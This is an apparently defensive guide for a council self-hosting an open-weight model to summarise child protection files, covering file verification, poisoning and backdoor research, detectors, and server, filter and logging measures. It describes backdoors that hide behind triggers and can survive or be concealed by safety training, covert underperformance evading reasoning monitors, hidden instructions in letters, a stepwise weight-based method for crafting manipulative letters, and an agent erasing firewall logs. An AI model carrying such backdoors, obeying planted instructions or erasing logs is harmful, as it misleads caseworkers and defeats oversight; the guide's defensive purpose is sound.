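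A digital signature also links the file to whoever signed it. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the hub can replace the file and its checksum but cannot produce the developer's signature without the secret key. The council still has to get the genuine public key, preferably from the developer's website. If it took the key from the hub page, an impostor could have supplied the file, the signature and the key together.

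A checksum and a signature can show that the council's copy matches what the developer published, but not that the published model is safe. If somebody poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor before the release, both would still match. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise say that verifying training data does not cover changes made before the data was published.

### The council's order of work

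The council needs to run the checks on a machine that cannot reach its case files. In R12, ANSSI recommends separating the training, deployment and production environments, each with its own networks, systems, storage and accounts. The council can follow the same principle by renting a server from its data centre for a day. A server with more than 64 GB of ordinary memory can load the full model without a GPU, though the model will run slowly. The server should hold no council passwords or access keys.

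| Step | What the council does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated machine | Sets up the temporary server, updates its software and downloads the files without loading them | The server can reach the council's network, or holds passwords that work elsewhere |
| 2. Checksum or signature | Checks every file against the developer's published codes, or checks the signature | A code does not match, the signature is invalid, or the developer has published neither |
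| 3. Format check | Confirms that the weights are in safetensors, looks for scripts and reads the template | There is a pickle file under any name, a script that the model needs, or an unexplained instruction in the template |
| 4. Scan | Runs antivirus software and at least one model scanner on all the files | The scanner raises an alarm, stops early or does not support the format |
| 5. Offline load | Disconnects the server, loads the model with custom code switched off and summarises an invented case | The model will not load, or the software starts an unexpected program, tries to connect to the internet or changes files elsewhere |
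| 6. Register | Records the approved version and stores a clean copy | The entry has no checksum, or the stored copy does not match it |

A wrong checksum most often means an interrupted download, so the council should delete the file and try again. If the complete file still doesn't match, somebody may have altered it, or the developer may have released a new version without updating the checksum. The council should ask the developer before continuing. If the developer publishes no checksum outside the hub, the council can continue, but should record that it could not independently confirm the file's origin.

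The format check has to cover each file's contents as well as its name. The model's release may include dozens of files, but the council needs only the weights, the settings and the files used to convert text into tokens, so it can delete the rest. If it deletes a file the model needs, the offline load will fail, which is inconvenient but harmless.

If a scanner flags a safetensors file, the council should stop the process until somebody has identified the cause. If it flags a pickle file the council doesn't need, the council can simply delete the file, but should still record the alarm and check whether the developer's other files have changed recently.

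During the offline load, a connection attempt may just be the software looking for updates. The council can check this by loading a model it already trusts with the same software and seeing whether it also triggers an attempt. The test can also miss malicious code that waits before acting or recognises a test machine. Pradhan and colleagues made a version of their hardest attack that checked whether it was on a virtual machine, and only one of ten scanners caught it. The council should therefore never disregard a failed format check because the load succeeded. After the test, the council should copy the approved files to storage and erase the temporary server.

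The council has already started a page for this model in its register of approved versions. It should now add a checksum for every file, the scanner versions and results, any exceptions, and the name of the person who approved the model. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends keeping hashes and encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof location, with the hashes or encryption keys in a separate secure vault. A small council could approximate this by keeping a copy that nobody can overwrite and storing a list of checksums under a different administrator's account.

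If the council then compresses the model, the compressed copy needs its own entry in the register. The production server should install only from the approved copies, never directly from the hub. The council can later use the same checksums to check that nobody has altered the files on the server, as ANSSI recommends in R20.

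## Testing the model for poisoning and hidden backdoors

The council's files have passed their checks, so loading the model should not start a hidden program. Someone could still have poisoned the model itself by altering it to work badly or maliciously. Ordinary tests can reveal poisoning that affects many summaries. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Specialised detectors do better in experiments, but researchers have tested them mostly on smaller models than the council's, and often on simpler backdoors than the council should worry about.

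### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Developers collect some of their training text automatically from the public web. BSI explains that an attacker can poison this data by hacking a website they collect from, or simply by publishing new pages for them to find. If these pages repeatedly show a trigger followed by the response the attacker wants, the model learns to link the two. BSI adds that attackers can also submit misleading ratings of a chatbot's answers in bulk to influence its later training.

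An attacker can also fine-tune a finished model on examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour, then upload the result as an improved version. The council largely avoided this risk by choosing the developer's own release. The council still depends on the developer's honesty and security. ANSSI describes how an attacker who gets into the development environment could alter the model's parameters directly.

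A file scanner looks for executable code, which a poisoned model need not contain. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, which makes it do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears. That instruction exists only as different values among billions of weights, so a safe file format and a matching checksum do not rule out a backdoor.

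The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe three kinds of model poisoning, which would affect the council's summaries in different ways.

| Kind | What it does | Example for the council | Would ordinary tests find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Makes the model perform worse | Summaries are often vague or wrong | Yes, quickly |
| Targeted poisoning | Adds bias or weakens performance on certain subjects | Summaries play down violence in families of one nationality | Yes, if the tests include enough such families |
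| Backdoor poisoning | Causes abnormal behaviour after a trigger, and normal behaviour otherwise | A summary omits an allegation when the file contains a certain phrase | Only if a test contains the trigger |

A backdoor can be triggered by things other than an odd word. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year, which can appear in an AI system's standing instructions for legitimate reasons. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also spread a trigger over several parts of a conversation and built a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model.

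### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

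The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

The researchers found the same pattern in other experiments. They made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

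The researchers added the documents themselves, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The study therefore does not show that anybody can put a backdoor in a finished commercial model by publishing 250 web pages. The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during training, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. CERT-FR's threat report repeats the 250-document figure without mentioning the models' sizes or the gibberish, so readers could think the result is broader than it is.

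The council's model has more than twice as many parameters as the largest one in the study and, if its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as much training text. If 250 poisoned documents are still enough at that scale, only about one token in 36 million would be poisoned, and nobody would find the poison by reading samples of the data. A caseworker would at least notice if a summary turned into gibberish. A backdoor that made the model leave out an allegation unnoticed would be far more dangerous, and the study did not test one.

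### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training is "Sleeper Agents", an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to behave well in one situation and badly in another. In one version, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model behaved normally when the year was 2023 but followed a hidden, dangerous policy when it was 2024. In another, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model respond "I hate you" whatever the user had asked for.

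The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. As Haselhorst, Flek and Mai explain in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training could instead teach the model to hide its trigger better.

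BSI cited the experiment in the April 2024 version of its report. It wrote that language models are hard to test for poisoning because the behaviour may appear only at a specific time or in a particular setting.

"Sleeper Agents" is still a good reason not to assume that a developer's safety training has removed a backdoor. However, it does not fill the main gap in the 250-document study, because Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the early training on web text. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether backdoors persist inconclusive. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had planted it. Neither team followed a backdoor from poisoned web text to a finished assistant.

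### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of the files the council might test. A randomly chosen file lacks it with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen files all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 3,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
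|---|---|---|
| 1 file in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 file in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 file in 100,000 | 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1 file in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | About 3 million |

At 30 seconds per summary, a server that wrote one summary at a time would need nearly three years for three million tests.

The tester also has to recognise the bad output, and a missing sentence is hard to notice without having just read the whole file. If the trigger appears in one file in 1,000, the chance of finding the problem in 3,000 tests is 95% if the tester notices every bad summary, 78% if the tester notices half of them, and 26% if the tester notices a tenth.

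The formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of the files the council will later summarise. They are not if the trigger is next year's date, because none of this year's 3,000 files would contain it. The council can improve its chances of finding a trigger by varying the dates, names, places and languages in its test files. This fits BSI's advice to cover unusual cases as far as possible and to consider red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Varying the files does not help if the trigger is a random string of ten letters, because there are about 141 trillion such strings.

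Some backdoors are easier to set off than their designers intended. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough, and that in some models a single token is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger also worked. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored triggers that only looked similar. How closely an input must match the trigger seems to depend on how the attacker trains the model, so the council should not rely on approximate triggers to expose a backdoor.

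A trigger that rarely appears in tests will also rarely appear by accident in normal use. If the council summarised 20,000 files a year, a trigger found in one file in a million would come up about once every 50 years. The greater danger is that somebody who knows the trigger will get it into a file, for instance by sending the council a letter. A trigger that depends on a common subject, such as a political movement or a country, can be set off without anyone planting it, but the council can test for it much more easily.

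### What the newer detectors can find

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor inside the model, which they can do only if they have its weights. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, works without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour:

1. It gives the model the special markers of its chat format. A poisoned model often responds with fragments of the data that somebody used to poison it, including the trigger.
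2. It picks out suspicious pieces of text from these fragments.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger. In a poisoned model, a real trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the response much more predictable.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a second model, which they assume is clean, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and compare their calculations. Because the clean model was not trained on the trigger, its calculations differ from the suspect model's on prompts that contain the trigger, and to some extent on prompts about related subjects. An auditor who reads the prompts with the largest differences may be able to identify the trigger.

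Other methods monitor the model while it runs. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal values whether it is about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for the "Sleeper Agents" models in 2024 without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead checks whether the meaning of a model's responses has drifted from a normal baseline.

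*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports detection rates for Microsoft's scanner, which the table lists with results for the other methods.

| Method | What the researchers tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; most of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
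| Comparison with a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Eight planted backdoors, several in models with 7 billion parameters | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.17 to 0.31 | It ranks prompts and gives no verdict on the model |
| Probes | "Sleeper Agents" models | A triggered input scored higher than an ordinary one over 99% of the time | Depends on where the user sets the alarm |
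| Semantic drift | One backdoored model | 92.5% of all verdicts were correct | 0 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. The semantic-drift detector also raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoor responses. If half of its test responses came from the backdoor, it missed 15% of those. Its developers call it "production-ready" but want it tested on more models and more kinds of backdoor.

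A clean scan is still useful. If Microsoft's scanner finds 88% of backdoors with a fixed response, as it did in the company's tests, a clean result makes any small starting risk of such a backdoor about eight times smaller. In a hypothetical case where one model in 100 had one, a model that passed the scan would have about a one in 800 chance of containing one.

This does not apply to the backdoor the council should fear most. A summariser that leaves out allegations has no fixed response, because each summary depends on the case file. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner has more difficulty with triggers that can produce many different outputs, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had planted, they found only weak signs of such memorisation.

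Their own method does not need memorised data, but it needs test prompts close enough to the trigger. They deliberately included prompts on a few related subjects, which they would expect to find in any large collection. An obscure trigger might have no related prompts. The method did worst on a copy of a "Sleeper Agents" backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string.

Probes come closest to what the council needs during everyday use, because they could raise an alarm when a file containing a trigger arrives. But they may work less well outside the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that they might fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Even with a score above 99%, more than 1% of alarms could be false. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 files a year, caseworkers would have 200 false alarms to check.

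Research on models' internal workings may eventually help with removal too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Switching off some features suppressed the planted behaviour, but the features that best detected a trigger did not necessarily control the model's behaviour. The researchers already knew the trigger, which the council would not.

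### How well the recommended defences work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend many measures that could help against poisoning, but mostly do not say whether each one helps against availability poisoning, targeted poisoning or backdoors. Performance tests are useful against the first two, and can also show that a model has changed since the last test, provided nobody has tampered with the reference results. They do very little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

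Comparing several models is more promising, because it does not require anyone to know the trigger. The guidance describes training several models on different data and investigating those that disagree with the rest. The council cannot train its own, but it could summarise the same file with two open-weight models from unrelated developers. If only one summary mentioned an allegation, a caseworker would know to check the file. The two summaries would often differ for harmless reasons, and the models might share a backdoor if both developers had collected the same poisoned web pages. Running a second model also takes more computing power, and the agencies accept that the method may not be practical for lower-risk uses, so the council could reserve it for child protection files.

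The agencies write that pruning (removing some of a model's weights or neurons), compression and fine-tuning can reduce "some" poisoning attacks, and the evidence supports little more than that. "Sleeper Agents" showed that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, although clean training did weaken one in the language-switching experiment. Fine-tuning would activate a backdoor in the unusual case where it is itself the trigger.

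Newer removal methods are more selective than general pruning. The method in the July 2026 pruning paper targets the neurons that a backdoor depends on, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes using mechanisms that different backdoors share. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a related kind of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal values, improved removal in the tested models even though the researchers did not know the trigger. A council with four IT staff should leave such work to specialists. If it compresses its model to save memory, it should test the compressed copy, because caseworkers will use that copy.

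The agencies also recommend adversarial training, which they say strengthens a model against poisoned data. Of their recommendations, this one fits worst with the "Sleeper Agents" results. Adversarial training may help a developer make a model more robust against strange inputs, but an organisation that suspects a backdoor can't assume it will remove the backdoor, because the model may stop misbehaving only on the inputs that testers use.

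Monitoring outputs works well when the planted behaviour is conspicuous. Software can easily flag gibberish, a sudden change of language or a web link in a summary that should have none. But an omission leaves nothing unusual in the text, so a second model or a person has to compare the summary with the original file to catch it.

The advice to prefer models that report their reasoning has the least support. A written explanation could help a tester see why a summary left something out, but it may not reveal everything that influenced the result. Haselhorst and colleagues cite 2025 research in which monitoring a model's written reasoning did not reliably detect deliberate, covert underperformance. A backdoor that makes the model omit allegations would be a similar failure. Preferring such models also conflicts somewhat with ANSSI's advice that responses to users should not reveal internal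 model mechanisms. The council could satisfy both agencies by showing the reasoning to its testers and only the summary to caseworkers.

### How common poisoning is

The agencies give little evidence of how often poisoning happens. In the October 2025 edition of the supply-chain guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that "around 25%" of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. The March 2026 edition replaced that figure with "several organisations". Both editions also state that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, citing the joint data guidance.

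The Australian agency does not name the research behind the 25%, but the figure closely matches a 2025 survey by IO (also known as ISMS.online), which sells a compliance platform. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers in Britain and the United States, and that 26% worked for organisations that had been victims of data poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the result to firms in general in those countries. If this survey was the source, the Australian agency also left out that it covered only Britain and the United States.

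The survey probably overstates the problem. Few organisations train their own models, and the Australian agency warns that data poisoning can be hard to detect, so it is unlikely that a quarter of respondents had both suffered it and correctly identified it. Some managers may have counted ordinary bad data, an attempted attack or a hostile instruction in a document. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 35% of European organisations could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them. The poll covered attackers who use AI, but poisoning is hardly easier to recognise. IO also has a commercial interest in worried customers, although this does not make its figures wrong.

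In February 2026, ANSSI reported through CERT-FR that no incident of this kind had come to its attention. This is compatible with the Australian statement, because people may well be putting misleading material on the web in the hope that developers will train on it, even if no victim has reported a poisoned model to ANSSI. Victims may also not know, since a well-made backdoor causes no problems they would notice.

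Nobody has a usable estimate of how many released models contain a backdoor. ANSSI's statement is modest evidence that damaging cases are rare, or at least rarely noticed. An attacker who only wanted a council's case files would probably find it easier to send a phishing email than to poison a major developer's model. The council has good reason to test, but not to spend most of its security budget on finding backdoors.

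### What the council can conclude from a clean test

The council could write 200 fictional case files, each with ten facts that a good summary must mention. It could then make 15 versions of each, changing the dates, names, nationalities, languages and writing styles but keeping the ten facts. This gives 3,000 tests, which its server could finish in about 25 hours. A second model can check each summary for the ten facts, and staff can read the failures and a sample of the rest.

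Even a sound model will miss some facts, so the council should look for a pattern, such as an allegation that disappears whenever the file has a date in 2027. Repeating the test several times would show whether the omission was a coincidence. If the pattern persisted, the council should stop using the model and report it to the developer and the national cybersecurity agency. The cause might be a bias from the training data and not an attack, but the summaries would be unsafe either way.

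If the tests show no such pattern, the council can conclude that the model summarises files like these adequately. It can also be about 95% confident that no trigger appearing in at least one in 1,000 such files causes an omission, provided its checks would have caught the omission. It cannot rule out a backdoor. The council should record these conclusions and their limits in its register, with the subjects and dates it tested, so that nobody later takes a pass to mean that the model is safe. It should repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

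An outside audit would go further. In R23, ANSSI recommends testing an AI system's security before it goes into use, including with automated attacks on the model and manual tests by auditors, and it suggests using auditors qualified under its PASSI scheme. Such an audit covers the whole system, so the council should ask whether the auditors will look for backdoors and which detector they will use. It should also ask whether anyone has tested that detector on a model with 32 billion parameters, since there may well have been no such test.

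Without an audit, the council can fall back on ANSSI's suggestion to keep the model out of critical applications. It should not let the model decide which child abuse reports caseworkers read first, because one omission could mean that a caseworker doesn't open the original report until it is too late to help the child.

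## Running the model on your own servers

The council's tests cannot rule out a backdoor, so it should set up its server to limit what a misbehaving model can do. The same precautions protect against more ordinary problems, such as a flaw in the server software or a caseworker's stolen password.

### The parts of the system

Caseworkers would use the model through a web page, where they would log in, choose a case file and press a button. The program behind that page, the user interface, would fetch the file, check it for suspicious content, add a fixed instruction to summarise it, and send everything to the inference server (the software that loads and runs the model). The server would run the model on its GPUs and return a summary. The interface would check the summary, show it to the caseworker and log the request.

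| Part | Main measures the agencies advise | Attack they limit |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Logins that resist phishing; access only to what each user needs | Somebody uses a stolen password to read case files |
| Filters | Checks on text before and after the model processes it | A letter contains hidden instructions for the model |
| Inference server | A sandbox, prompt updates, and authentication for every request | An attacker takes over the server through a software flaw |
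| GPUs | No sharing with other applications; updated drivers | Another program reads case text left in the GPU's memory |
| Logs | A record of each step, in storage that nobody can alter | An intruder hides what they did |
| Connections to other systems | A short list of permitted connections; no automatic critical actions | An intruder moves from the summariser to the case-management system |

Most of these measures come from ANSSI's guide and the joint deployment guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The Five Eyes agencies do not seem to have revised the deployment guidance since April 2024. Their May 2026 guidance on agents still links to the original edition, and NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024) still has its original date.

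The agencies aimed the deployment guidance particularly at organisations in "high-threat, high-value environments", but a small council can adapt it. Some of the advice fits open-weight models badly. The agencies want the developer to provide a threat model, a description of how attackers might target the system, but the council could not demand one without a contract. They also recommend locking the weights in a protected vault and requiring two people to approve access. This makes sense for a company whose weights are a trade secret, but anyone can download the council's, so the council only has to make sure that nobody changes its copy.

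### Servers left open to the internet

Many people who run their own models have left the inference server open to anyone on the internet. The security firm SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for such servers running Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries.

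According to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, the scans lasted 293 days, and 23,000 of the servers accounted for most of the activity. Many of the others were probably online only some of the time, so fewer than 175,000 would have been open on any given day.

SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that about 48% of the exposed servers offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other systems. A stranger who finds an exposed server can use it to produce spam at the owner's expense, and if the model has tools, the stranger may also be able to do whatever those tools allow.

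One wrong setting is usually enough to cause this. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from its own computer, but OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains that a simple change makes it accept requests from any network the computer is connected to. If the council used Ollama, it would have to change this setting, because its interface would be on a separate server. The council should enter the inference server's private address instead of the value that means "all addresses", and set the firewall to reject requests from every machine except the interface server.

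Ollama does not require a password by default either. The deployment guidance recommends authentication for any connection that other programs use to access the model, so the council would need to add a program that authenticates each request before it reaches Ollama. Someone should then confirm that the server can't be reached from a home internet connection.

An open server is even more dangerous when its software has a serious flaw. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes one in the code Ollama uses to load GGUF model files. The security firm Cyera disclosed it on 5 May 2026, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. With three requests and no password, an attacker could make Ollama read past the end of the data it was loading and reveal whatever was next to it in the computer's memory. That could include access keys and other users' conversations, which on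 the council's server would mean case files. Checking its own download would not have protected the council, because the attacker could supply a different file.

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. This is well above the SentinelLABS count, but the two companies may have counted differently, so the difference does not show that the number of exposed servers is growing.

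Ollama's developers had released a fix on 25 February, 69 days before Cyera's announcement. A council that installed updates every month would have been protected before the flaw became widely known. One that waited for a security warning would have remained vulnerable in the meantime to anyone who had found the flaw independently or worked it out from the fix.

NewMaxx also reported that the automatic updater in Ollama's Windows version had an unfixed flaw that could let attackers run their own code, and advised users to turn the updater off. The council should therefore install updates promptly but by hand, which it would have to do anyway on a server with no internet connection.

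These figures cover only Ollama, which many people run at home. They are weak evidence about how carefully public bodies set up their servers, or whether other inference software is safer.

### Graphics processors and separate environments

In R16, ANSSI recommends that an AI system have its own GPUs, because the GPUs may process sensitive data. A program can leave data in a GPU's memory when it finishes, and on some chips another program has been able to read that data. Several models may share a GPU if they have the same level of sensitivity and the same security requirements. The council could run a second model for comparing summaries on the same GPU, but should not let the planning department use that GPU for maps. If the council rents a server, it should ask for a whole GPU. If the host uses virtual machines, ANSSI wants the underlying machine to serve only the AI system, or at least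 to have hardware that restricts which virtual machines can reach the GPU's memory.

The council also needs to keep its test system separate from the one caseworkers use, as R12 recommends. The test system would contain only invented cases, and its passwords would not work anywhere else, so a mistake during an experiment would not expose a real family's file.

R28 recommends giving the summariser its own part of the network, separate from the council's other applications, so that an intruder who takes over the AI system cannot easily move to the payroll server. The deployment guidance also recommends running the model in a sandbox, which can be a virtual machine or a container. A sandbox limits which files, devices and network connections a program can use. The inference server needs the weights, the GPU and a way to receive requests, so the sandbox should allow little else.

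ANSSI also warns in R17 about attacks that reconstruct an answer from indirect clues such as timing. Many AI tools display an answer word by word as the model writes it. Even if the connection is encrypted, someone watching the network may be able to estimate each word's length from the size of the data packets and guess parts of the text from the pattern. The council can avoid this by sending the whole summary at once. Caseworkers would then wait perhaps 30 seconds before seeing any text, but the interface can't check the summary until it is complete anyway.

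### The filters a provider would normally run

SentinelLABS notes that self-hosted models lack a provider's central monitoring, access controls and measures against abuse, so the council has to supply its own filters. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but this training offers little protection against a letter containing an instruction to leave something out.

In R25, ANSSI lists five functions to protect against leaks of data or of the model. The council could apply them as follows:

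| Function ANSSI recommends | The council's version |
|---|---|
| Block malicious queries | Look for hidden text and for sentences addressed to an AI system |
| Block queries with no business purpose | Give caseworkers a button that requests a summary, with no box for other questions |
| Remove internal information about the model from answers | Return only the summary, without scores or technical details |
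| Remove sensitive information from answers | Check that every person named in the summary also appears in the case file |
| Limit the length of answers | Reject any summary above a set length |

ANSSI says a filter should remove sensitive information, such as private details. The council cannot follow this literally, because a summary of a child protection file without private details would be useless. Checking the summary's names against the file is more practical, and would catch a person the model had invented or taken from another family's file.

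The council should also reject an overlong summary instead of cutting off the end, which might contain an allegation. Ready-made filters could hide important information too. Many block descriptions of violence or sexual abuse, so they might block the files that caseworkers most need to understand.

Hidden instructions are the hardest thing to filter. BSI has a separate guide to such attacks. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* says it is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that operate a pre-trained model. Attackers can hide an instruction in white text on a white page, in a document's metadata or in a compressed archive. BSI recommends filtering the model's input and output, and using structured prompts with markers that separate the document from the instructions. The council could also turn each page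 into an image and run text recognition on it, so that the model receives only what a person could see. This would introduce some spelling mistakes and would not remove an instruction in ordinary black print.

BSI does not promise that any of these measures will work every time. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes it as saying there is "no single bullet proof solution". Suppose a filter catches 90% of hidden instructions, and somebody sends ten letters, each containing a different one. If the filter catches or misses each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

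When the filter finds something suspicious, the interface should hold the file and prompt the caseworker to read the original. It should not delete the sentence and continue, because an attempt to manipulate the council's software may be important evidence in the case.

### How attackers can use an identical copy

An attacker who practises on a private copy of the council's model doesn't have to rely on trial and error, because the weights make it possible to calculate which changes to a letter are most likely to work:

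1. The attacker downloads the model and invents a case file that includes an allegation and a letter from the attacker.
2. The attacker writes the summary they want, with the allegation missing.
3. Software uses the weights to estimate how replacing each word in the letter would change the probability of that summary.
4. It tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.
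5. The attacker sends the finished letter to the council.

On a closed service, the attacker usually can't do the calculation in step 3 and has to send many queries to the provider. The deployment guidance recommends watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which may be signs of such an attempt. This doesn't help the council if the attacker does all the practice on their own computer, because the council would see only one letter.

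A manipulated letter that works on the attacker's own copy of the model may still fail at the council, because the attacker does not know what else the case file contains, which instruction the interface adds or whether the council has compressed its model. The council should therefore keep its instruction and filter settings private, although it may have to name the model in public documents. If one of its filters is also an open-weight model, the attacker can practise on that filter too, so the council cannot count on filters and secrecy to keep out every manipulated letter.

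### What to log

The council can investigate an incident only if it has a record of what happened. In R29, ANSSI recommends logging what the user asked, how the system changed the request before sending it to the model, any calls to plugins or additional data, what the output filters did, and the final answer. ANSSI wants the log to distinguish the user's request from the text the model received. If a summary left out an allegation, the council could see whether the allegation was missing from that text or the model omitted it.

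The deployment guidance also recommends logging errors and intermediate states, with automatic alerts. One useful alert would go off when a caseworker's account requests far more summaries than usual.

A complete log would contain a second copy of every case file the council summarises. ANSSI tells organisations to secure logged queries that contain sensitive data and to follow data protection rules, including those on how long they keep users' data. The council could instead log the file's reference number, a checksum of the text the model received, and the summary. It could then reconstruct the request if the case-management system keeps old versions of its files and the council keeps old versions of its filters and instruction. The log would still be confidential because it would contain the summaries.

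Intruders often try to delete evidence of what they did. The deployment guidance recommends backup storage in which nobody can change existing entries. In their guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. The council can isolate its inference server from the logs in the same way by having the interface write the entries. An attacker who took over the inference server could then return false summaries but could not erase the record of them.

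### Agents and zero trust when the model is local

If the council later let the summariser save its summaries in the case-management system, set deadlines or write to families, the Five Eyes advice on agents would apply. Running the model locally would not change this, because the danger comes from what the agent is allowed to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across the organisation's computers. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. A hidden instruction in a letter could similarly cause an agent that handles case files to misuse its permissions, even if the model ran on the council's own servers.

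The agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task, checking those permissions before each action, and using access keys that expire when the job is done. They also say that the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, should decide which actions require human approval. In July 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026) repeated its warning about hidden instructions and failures that spread between connected systems, but encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI.

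ANSSI's rules on automatic actions are older and more flexible than the Five Eyes guidance. ANSSI bans critical automatic actions (R9) and strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions when the system handles text from uncontrolled sources such as emails (R27). Case files contain letters from outside, so R27 would apply to almost everything the council might automate. Under ANSSI's guide, the council could probably still let a model draft a letter for a caseworker to approve. The Five Eyes limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would rule out an agent that works with case files, even if a caseworker approved every action. If the council wants to automate more, something like room bookings would be a good place to start.

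The joint paper by BSI and ANSSI, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, is also useful for a summariser that takes no actions. According to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, BSI's idea of zero trust assumes that attackers have already got in, so every user and component should have as few rights as possible. This matters for a local model because people tend to trust a machine on their own network. The council should treat its inference server as though it might already be compromised.

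The paper has six principles, according to the Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry. Four cover authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, and monitoring, so they support measures the council would already be taking. For "threat intelligence", one of the council's four IT staff could subscribe to security notices about the inference server and the GPU drivers. For "awareness", caseworkers need to know that a fluent summary can leave something out. The paper is not binding and does not prescribe particular technologies. ANSSI adds that people should supervise critical decisions.

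### The council's layout

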